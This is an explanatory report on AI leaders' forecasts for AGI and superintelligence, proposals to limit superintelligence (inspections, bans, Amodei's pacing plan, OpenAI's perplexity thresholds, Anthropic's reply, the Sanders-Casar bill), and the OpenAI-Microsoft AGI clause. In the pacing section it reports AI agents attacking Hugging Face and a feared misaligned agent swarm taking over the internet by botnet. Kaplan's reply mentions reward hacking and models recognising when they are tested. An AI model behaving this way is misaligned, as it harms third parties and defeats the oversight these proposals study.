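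| Date of statement | Time given | Calendar date | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Within ten years | By May 2033 | AI beyond expert skill in most fields |
| September 2024 | "A few thousand days" | March 2030 at 2,000 days, June 2038 at 5,000 | Superintelligence |
| September 2025 | By 2030 | By 2030 | Models that do things people cannot |
| February 2026 | "A couple of years" | About 2028 | Early versions of superintelligence |

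Altman's forecast date has moved closer. The end of 2028 is about 1,560 days after his September 2024 statement, which is hard to describe as "a few thousand". If "a few" means three, that statement pointed to December 2032, so he brought the date forward by about four years in seventeen months. The May 2023 statement is weaker evidence of a change, since 2028 is also within ten years of 2023.

The meaning has changed too, most importantly through the phrase "early versions". *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Altman told the same audience that superintelligence "at some point on its development curve" would be a better chief executive than any human. An early version might come before that point, so OpenAI could announce early superintelligence in 2028 with a system that fails the test Altman proposed in December 2025. Nobody can work out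 how much of the four years comes from faster progress and how much from the easier target, because Altman has not described an early version.

He also predicted in February that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. This prediction is mainly about total capacity, so several billion copies of a model no more capable than an average person might fulfil it, even though no single copy would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

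### From one date to the other

Calculating the gap between AGI and superintelligence requires a date for each, and few speakers have given both in one statement. The table adds other leaders' dates. A blank cell means only that the statement in that row contains no date for that level.

| Speaker | Date of statement | AGI | Superintelligence | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son | October 2023 | By 2033 | | |
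| Altman | September 2024 | | 2030 to 2038 | |
| Son | June 2025 | | By 2035 | |
| Pachocki | October 2025 | | Possibly before 2035 | |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 | 2030 to 2045 | Not separated |
| Altman | December 2025 | Already past | | |
| Altman | February 2026 | "Pretty close" | About 2028, in early versions | At most about two years |
| Hassabis | February 2026 | By 2031 | | |
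| Huang | March 2026 | Reached | | |
| Brockman | Spring 2026 | About 2028 | | |
| Brockman | September 2026 | Reached | | |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | By 2029 | | |

Pachocki's date is from Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. The first of Hassabis's dates is from *Sam Altman ennustaa superälyä vuoteen 2028 mennessä* (2026), an article on the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja.

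The gap Altman implies between AGI and superintelligence is short under either of his dates for AGI. If AGI was close in February 2026, early superintelligence would follow within about two years. If AGI had already arrived by December 2025, the gap is two to three years plus however long AGI had existed by then. At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, he had predicted "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. Either he meant a large difference in ability that AI would cover quickly, or he later came to expect a much shorter wait.

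The two-year gap between Son's dates for AGI and ASI is misleading, because he gave each date as a round ten years from the day he spoke, and the second was a business goal for SoftBank. Such a short gap would also be surprising, since he puts ASI at 10,000 times human intelligence and AGI at no more than ten times.

Dario Amodei does not fit the table because his term "powerful AI" covers both AGI and superintelligence, so there is hardly any gap between the two to put dates on. Salkunrakentaja reports that Amodei expects AI to surpass people at almost everything by 2027. The same article describes Musk's timelines as even more optimistic but gives no year. Zuckerberg told his staff in June 2025 that superintelligence was "coming into sight", a phrase that does not specify a date.

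Subtracting one person's AGI date from another's superintelligence date can give a negative gap. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI requires every human cognitive ability, says it could arrive in 2029, a year after Altman's date for early superintelligence. The two men are describing different systems, so the gap doesn't imply that superintelligence will come before AGI.

Hassabis's statements are clearer evidence than Altman's that expected timelines have shortened. In February 2026 he thought AGI could come within five years and said his definition of it had never changed. By October he expected it within three years. The latest date in his estimate therefore moved from 2031 to 2029 in eight months, although he might also have given 2029 as his best guess in February.

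### Outside forecasts

Researchers and forecasters outside the companies mostly expect a longer wait, but they disagree widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that superintelligence could emerge in one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The article appeared in September 2026, so the range runs from 2027 to 2036, with Altman's date of 2028 near the early end.

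The same article quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who said that today's AI is "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. Both start from the advantages people still have, and West cites multitasking as an example. Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon give more weight to AI that speeds up AI research, which could remove those advantages quickly.

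Salkunrakentaja cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which respondents gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at most tasks before the end of the decade. That level of ability is closer to AGI, as OpenAI's Charter defines it, than to superintelligence. Altman expects early versions of superintelligence around 2028, so his forecast differs from the survey's by more than the dates alone suggest.

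Live Science cites a 2025 study of over 8,000 predictions, in which some experts put the chance of human-level AGI within a few decades at about 50%. Both this study and the survey predate the advances of autumn 2026. A large collection of predictions also changes slowly as news comes in, because the older predictions stay in it. Such figures therefore reflect experts' past expectations better than their current ones.

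Estimates of the time between AGI and superintelligence are rarer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, which leaves roughly 16 years for AI to accelerate. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. The AI Futures Project's range puts superintelligence within ten years, so if AGI has not arrived yet, the gap must be less than ten years.

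It's tempting to obtain an interval from a survey by subtracting the median date for AGI from the median date for superintelligence. This can give the wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2033 | 6 years |
| B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |

The median date is 2028 for AGI and 2033 for superintelligence, a difference of five years, but the gap is only one year in two of the three futures. To measure this gap, a survey needs a direct question about how long superintelligence would take once AGI existed, with both terms defined in the question.

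### How the predictions could fail

A prediction can fail only if its deadline and target are clear enough for others to check. The table uses the speaker's own standard where there is one.

| Claim or forecast | When to judge it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, March 2026: AI can build a billion-dollar company | Now | No AI agent has built one |
| Brockman, September 2026: AGI is here | Now | The best models still fail at many ordinary tasks on a computer |
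| Altman, February 2026: early superintelligence | End of 2028 | The best people, with AI to help, still run companies and laboratories better |
| Altman, February 2026: most intellectual capacity is in data centres | End of 2028 | Nobody can tell without a unit of intellectual capacity |
| Hassabis, October 2026: AGI | October 2029 | AI still lacks a cognitive ability that people have |
| Son, June 2025: the era of ASI | June 2035 | Nobody can tell without a unit for his multiple of 10,000 |
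| AI Futures Project: superintelligence | September 2036 | People still outperform AI at important cognitive tasks |
| Altman, September 2024: superintelligence | June 2038 | No machine meets his test even after 5,000 days |
| Sutskever, November 2025: a human-level learner that becomes superhuman | November 2045 | No machine learns new jobs as well as a person |

Huang and Brockman made claims about the present, which can already be judged. On the available evidence, Brockman's claim does not meet the standard he set in the spring. Huang's is undecided, because AI may be able to build such a company but nobody has yet let it try for long enough.

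If Altman's prediction for 2028 appears to fail, he could point to the words "early versions", unless OpenAI has first said what an early version must be able to do. He also used the words "may" and "could", so he would not strictly be wrong if the event didn't happen. The surveyed researchers took a clearer position with their 10% estimate. If AI outperforms people at most tasks before 2030, that estimate will have been too low.

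Among the leaders who still place AGI in the future, Hassabis has made the forecast that is easiest to prove wrong. If AI systems still lacked a single ability in 2029, such as continual learning, his forecast would fail, even if they scored highly on other abilities.

OpenAI's next models may provide an earlier check. Altman said on 2 December 2026 that they would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). To fit that description, they would have to be smarter than any person. If they still need an expert to correct their ordinary office work, they will not fit it in any general sense, whatever they prove in mathematics.

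## Proposals to limit superintelligence

Two days before Altman described OpenAI's next models in those terms, he and Brockman proposed that developers limit how far AI may exceed people. Several proposals, including theirs, would restrict superintelligence much more tightly than other AI. Depending on the proposal, anyone building superintelligence would face international inspections, a limit on its ability or a prison sentence, while less capable systems would be subject to lighter rules or a temporary pause. If any of these proposals became binding, what a company could legally build would depend on how superintelligence was defined.

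### Inspectors above a threshold

OpenAI first proposed separate rules for superintelligence in May 2023. *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, said that within ten years AI systems might do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It compared the risk to that of nuclear energy and said the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

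The new agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they released a system. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily before individual countries put it into practice. The three founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project that governments would set up or by agreeing on a maximum rate of progress per year.

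Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI considered the risks of 2023 systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. It feared that regulating them like superintelligence would draw attention away from superintelligence itself.

OpenAI described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than AGI but did not say whether AGI would meet the threshold for inspection. If the threshold were set at superintelligence, a company could build AGI without being inspected. Inspections that began only after a superintelligence existed might come too late to contain it, so a useful threshold would have to be lower. A limit on computing power could serve as such a threshold, because an agency can count a project's chips before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

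The founders argued against trying to prevent superintelligence. Because the cost of building it was falling each year and more developers were working on it, they thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

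The same draft quotes a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Because the threshold was an existing model, developers could tell roughly which new systems the letter covered. The 2025 demand allows much more progress, since a model can far exceed GPT-4 without being a superintelligence, but it has no time limit. It is also harder to apply, because a developer could dispute whether a new system was a superintelligence.

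The condition about scientific consensus creates a further difficulty because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it, based on theory and experiments with weaker systems. People who support the condition but think such evidence will never be convincing enough are in effect supporting a permanent ban.

Sanders used the two appeals to support a restriction that does not require a definition of superintelligence. His bill, introduced on 25 March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors can easily identify data centre construction, but the ban would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

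### A limit on speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked the industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

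He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

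Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared working on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, so an extra year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability" would greatly reduce the risk.

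"Critical levels of capability" is as vague as "superintelligence", but Amodei's plan depends less on a precise definition than a ban would. Regulators can limit how fast capability grows without deciding where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. But such a limit only delays each level. If developers were allowed to double their effective compute once a year, for example, they could still increase it about a thousandfold in ten years.

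The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came closer to specifying what companies must not do. It outlined principles for legislation in November, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei again used the term "powerful AI" and called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable.

Altman supported the September plan and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed it too, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a company could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

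The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was itself racing to superintelligence and causing others to race. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that a company at the front can raise the industry's safety standards more effectively but also speeds up the whole field.

### A limit relative to people

*People must remain in control of the future*, the statement that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, is more about how capable AI becomes than how fast it develops. It starts from the idea that solving alignment, the task of OpenAI's former Superalignment team, might not be enough. OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people were vastly unable to understand it. For example, if such a system recommended an economic policy for reasons that nobody could follow, people could still accept or reject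 the advice, but they would have no way to judge it.

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as they became more confident in their safety techniques and as human capabilities grew. OpenAI did not say whether human capabilities include what people can do with AI assistants, as they do in its April definition of superintelligence. If so, the limits would rise as the assistants improved and might never restrict a system that people could use as an assistant.

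Their second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, OpenAI would mainly ask whether people can still monitor the model. The company wants rivals to accept the same rules so that a cautious developer does not fall behind. It reported that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost".

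In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever said that superintelligence would be very hard to stop. The 2026 statement does not address that argument. A few companies could keep to a common limit while others, including developers in countries outside the agreement, exceeded it.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds largely by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had made the case on 22 November in a blog post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". The tester shows the model a text one piece at a time and records the probability that the model gave to each correct next piece before seeing it. For a text of $N$ pieces, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$:

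$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives each correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gives one correct word a probability of one half and the next a probability of one eighth also has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

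Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy loss, so a perplexity of 4 is reported as about 1.39. The table gives the scores that Pachocki published, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct piece, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

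| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

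The link between prediction and intelligence is plausible because good predictions often require understanding. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model must have memorised the answer or be able to multiply. Pachocki also argued that the usual benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. Perplexity can keep falling after that, and a developer can measure it before releasing a model.

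A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over limits on computing power. Better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power gets looser every year, whereas a limit on perplexity would account for those gains. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who made a similar point in a personal capacity.

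Pachocki proposed that developers keep their models above an agreed perplexity until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example was a successor to reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

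### Why the score does not measure distance from people

Altman and Brockman wanted limits relative to people. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it measures how well a model predicts text and, unlike an IQ score, involves no comparison with people. Developers can calculate perplexity, unlike the Legg-Hutter score, but neither measure has a particular value that marks human level.

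Testing people on the same text would not solve the problem. A good novelist would often fail to guess the next word of another writer's novel, and a model that guessed better would not necessarily be the better writer. OpenAI's test text also consists only of the company's own computer code, so a lower score on it is poor evidence about a system's ability to negotiate a treaty or run a hospital.

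No one can tell how much new ability a given fall in perplexity will bring. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks and that the lowest achievable score is unknown. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as a name a programmer picked at random, so even a vastly superhuman system could not reach a perplexity of 1.

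Comparing companies is also difficult because each divides text into pieces differently. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 100 pieces and its model gives each correct piece a probability of one quarter, for a perplexity of 4. If a rival's software splits the same passage into 50 longer pieces and its model gives the whole passage the same probability, that model's perplexity is 16. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

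### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published the scores of Anthropic's models, but argued that perplexity misses too much.

Developers measure perplexity after pre-training, the first stage of building a model. They then use reinforcement learning to train it to write programs, solve scientific problems and act as an agent. This second stage can make a model far more capable while the score from the first stays the same. Kaplan compared the scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures for OpenAI's models appear in a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

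| Model | Log-perplexity after pre-training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical perplexity, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

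Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, for example by training a model to be worse at predicting the test text while barely affecting its useful abilities. Companies that could not improve pre-training would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

A limit on pre-training might work against safety. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pre-training had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that this result is hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them.

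His objections rule out a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI had proposed using it "alongside other evaluations". If a model had to stay within several limits at once, a capability benchmark could stop o3 even though the perplexity limit did not. The companies therefore disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity.

Kaplan preferred a combination of capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. He also suggested that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Musk's suggestion would not cover this internal use because it would restrict only public release.

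None of these measures alone shows how far a system exceeds people. Benchmarks can do so only if testers give people the same tasks, with or without AI assistance. Above the human level, both benchmarks and METR's time horizon have no human results for comparison.

### What American law means by superintelligence

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Individuals who recklessly violated some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Because the ban would carry criminal penalties, it needs a clearer definition of what is forbidden than a voluntary agreement between companies does.

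Sanders and Casar narrowed their description of superintelligence before introducing their bill. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would have covered AGI as well. Their press release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed human performance in most fields, which would exclude a machine exactly at the human level.

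The later wording still overlaps with some definitions of AGI. A system that met the definition in OpenAI's Charter would outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a prosecutor could argue that it exceeded people in most fields. The law might then prohibit OpenAI from achieving the goal in its mission statement. The press release also doesn't specify which people the machine has to exceed. If the standard is the median adult, the best models of 2026 may already meet it.

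Both versions contain an alternative test, which a system meets if it is capable of disempowering humanity. This test does not require general ability, so a system that could only design lethal viruses might meet it, although it would ordinarily be called a narrow superhuman AI.

The bill has a simpler threshold for less capable systems. The Standard reports that the House version generally counts a system as advanced AI if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies could not train or modify such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set safety rules. The head of the department would adjust the threshold each year. This would be necessary if algorithms keep improving about threefold annually, because after two years developers could get the result of 10²⁵ operations with about a ninth as many. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude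 models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold ten times higher would not cover them.

Neither chamber has passed the bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form the party's AI legislation would take. President Trump, who could veto a ban, told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

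Two earlier Senate bills treat AGI and superintelligence separately. One would have the Secretary of Defense set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025). The other, summarised by Congress Docket, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to help Congress evaluate the risks of artificial superintelligence.

Trump used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. He disliked "artificial" because it made intelligence sound fake, and on 29 September he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, says the new term covers "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in existing law. That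 law includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, 2026), so the new term also covers spam filters.

On the same day, Amodei, Brockman, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The commitments are voluntary and apply to companies that develop or deploy "frontier models", whether or not these surpass humans. Altman later presented perplexity as a way to develop the common standards the signatories had promised.

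The executive order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of Super Intelligence. The government did not have to publish the proposal, and only Congress can change the existing law, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill with the order still in force, federal officials would have to ban artificial superintelligence while calling all AI "Super Intelligence".

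## Why company leaders changed their vocabulary

OpenAI had one name for its goal in 2018, and by 2026 its leaders were switching between two. Zuckerberg had earlier said that Meta was committed to "building full general intelligence", but in June 2025 he named its new laboratory after superintelligence. People inside and outside the companies have suggested several reasons for such changes:

- AI systems came so close to AGI that it no longer sounded ambitious.
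- The word was too vague to be useful.
- Contracts made it costly to say that AGI had arrived.
- A larger goal helped companies raise money and recruit.
- The public had come to fear AGI or to laugh at it.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and different leaders may have had different reasons. The contract explanation is the easiest to test, because the contract began, changed and ended on known dates.

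### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. Instead, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The prefix "pre-" mattered because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This condition suited OpenAI's mission, since no investor would own a technology meant to benefit everyone. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) collected the wording from each stage of the agreement.

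According to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, OpenAI's nonprofit board had to decide when AGI had arrived. The definition in OpenAI's Charter gave the board little guidance, and two companies with billions of dollars at stake could argue for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work".

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under the undisclosed agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

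The figure makes sense as a commercial term. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, so a system that met the test could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed, and losing the technology after that would hurt Microsoft less. The test is an odd description of a machine because profit depends on prices, competitors and electricity bills as well as on ability. Two companies could run identical systems and only one of them would have AGI. A program that only placed advertisements might also qualify if it ran for enough years. The test concerned the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a system met it before the money came in. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the financial test "a stark departure" from OpenAI's public definition and doubt that a focus on profit leads to the most useful products.

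The contract also barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, Goldman and Kahn reported. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Microsoft therefore stood to lose OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived and was not allowed to prepare a replacement. By August 2025, it had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. It was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal.

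Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported its plan to become a public benefit corporation. Microsoft received a 27% stake, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue-sharing arrangement, although Microsoft (2025) noted that the payments would be spread over a longer period. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI. It could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI*.

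In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said they had not changed the contractual definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. It remained unclear whether the definition still included the $100 billion test.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms without mentioning AGI. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

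| Period | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| From July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| From 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, using a test of about $100 billion in profits | The same rights |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Exclusivity, its share of revenue and access to research methods, which would end after 2030 in any case |
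| From 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

### Did the contract change the words?

While the clause lasted, people at both companies had reason to be careful about saying "AGI". Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to its largest backer, so a careless public claim could have started a legal dispute. Goldman cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could complicate a later declaration of AGI. This is the best available evidence that the contract affected what OpenAI was willing to publish. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a financial interest in the matter when he complained in February 2025 about companies claiming AGI milestones for themselves.

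The clause is a much weaker explanation for why leaders adopted the word "superintelligence". OpenAI wrote about superintelligence in May and July 2023, while the clause was in force, but it was discussing safety and regulation. Sutskever and Leike also gave a technical reason for choosing the word. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, which would be odd if the company were trying to avoid the term. In December 2025, when the expert panel was already part of the contract, he proposed that everyone agree AGI had gone "whooshing by". He added that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on a definition.

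A clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft cannot explain a change across the whole industry, because other leaders changed their vocabulary without any known clause of this kind. Son, Wu and Zuckerberg all adopted the term "superintelligence", and Dario Amodei replaced "AGI" with "powerful AI".

Events after April 2026 fit the contract explanation better. Six weeks after the clause ended, Altman and Pachocki promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". In September, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". If OpenAI had offered customers an AGI a year earlier, Microsoft would have had to ask whether it still had any right to the technology.

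However, Altman and Brockman's statement of November 2026 refers only to superintelligence, even though OpenAI was by then free to use the term AGI. OpenAI's models had also improved a great deal by the summer of 2026, which could by itself explain the new confidence about AGI. The dates therefore suggest only that the contract clause may have discouraged OpenAI from calling a product AGI. Internal messages about how its leaders chose the phrase "personal AGI" would be much stronger evidence.

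Microsoft's contract explains the timing of its superintelligence team but not the name. Suleyman announced the team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the company won the right to pursue AGI, so he could have called it an AGI team. Instead he used a word he had already been using in July, and wrote that Microsoft rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". Until October, the contract banned Microsoft from AGI research. A different word may have been convenient then, but the ban would hardly have permitted research on something even more capable.

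### A goal that came too close

Altman's own explanation, in January 2025, was that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was looking beyond it. A company that keeps announcing a goal many people think it has already reached will sound unambitious. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, lists serious claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while other people still thought it was at least a decade away.

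This explanation also fits "personal AGI", since a company can sell AGI only if the term refers to something it can make. Hassabis, by contrast, has kept a definition of AGI that no existing system comes near, and he has not needed another word for his goal.

The explanation that AGI had come too close fits the summer of 2025 less well. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, and many people who had expected a breakthrough found only modest improvements. Goertzel, who had helped popularise the term AGI, said the model was nowhere near it. Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" on CNBC that summer. Goldman attributes the retreat from the word largely to fears that progress was slowing.

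The disappointment over GPT-5 cannot have caused the earlier changes, because Altman had announced the turn to superintelligence seven months before and Zuckerberg had named his laboratory in June. The disappointment may have given Altman a reason to play down AGI, but he had already said in December 2024 that AGI would matter less than people thought.

### A word that stopped pointing anywhere

Altman and Dario Amodei have both complained that "AGI" is imprecise. The complaint is fair, but the term was no more precise in 2018, when OpenAI built its mission around it. Toner best explains why the vagueness became a problem only later.

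She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no central definition. People disagree about whether AGI must match humans or exceed them, and whether the test is all tasks, only cognitive ones, or the ability to learn. These differences hardly mattered when AI could do little more than filter spam or read postcodes, because every version of AGI was far away in roughly the same direction. If AI had then improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

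AI has improved unevenly, so it meets some definitions of AGI and is still far from others. One person now uses "AGI" to mean a 2025 chatbot that can use a search engine, while another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and both think they are discussing the same thing. Toner believes the term had outlived its usefulness by late 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier systems were not.

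Toner distinguishes two reasons people use the term "AGI". Some want to predict a sudden change in the world, and she advises them to name the event that would cause it, such as AI doing all AI research, adapting to new work as well as people do, or no longer needing people to supply its electricity and chips. Others only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. For them, she considers "superintelligence" the simplest single term, by which she means AI far smarter than people in most or all ways.

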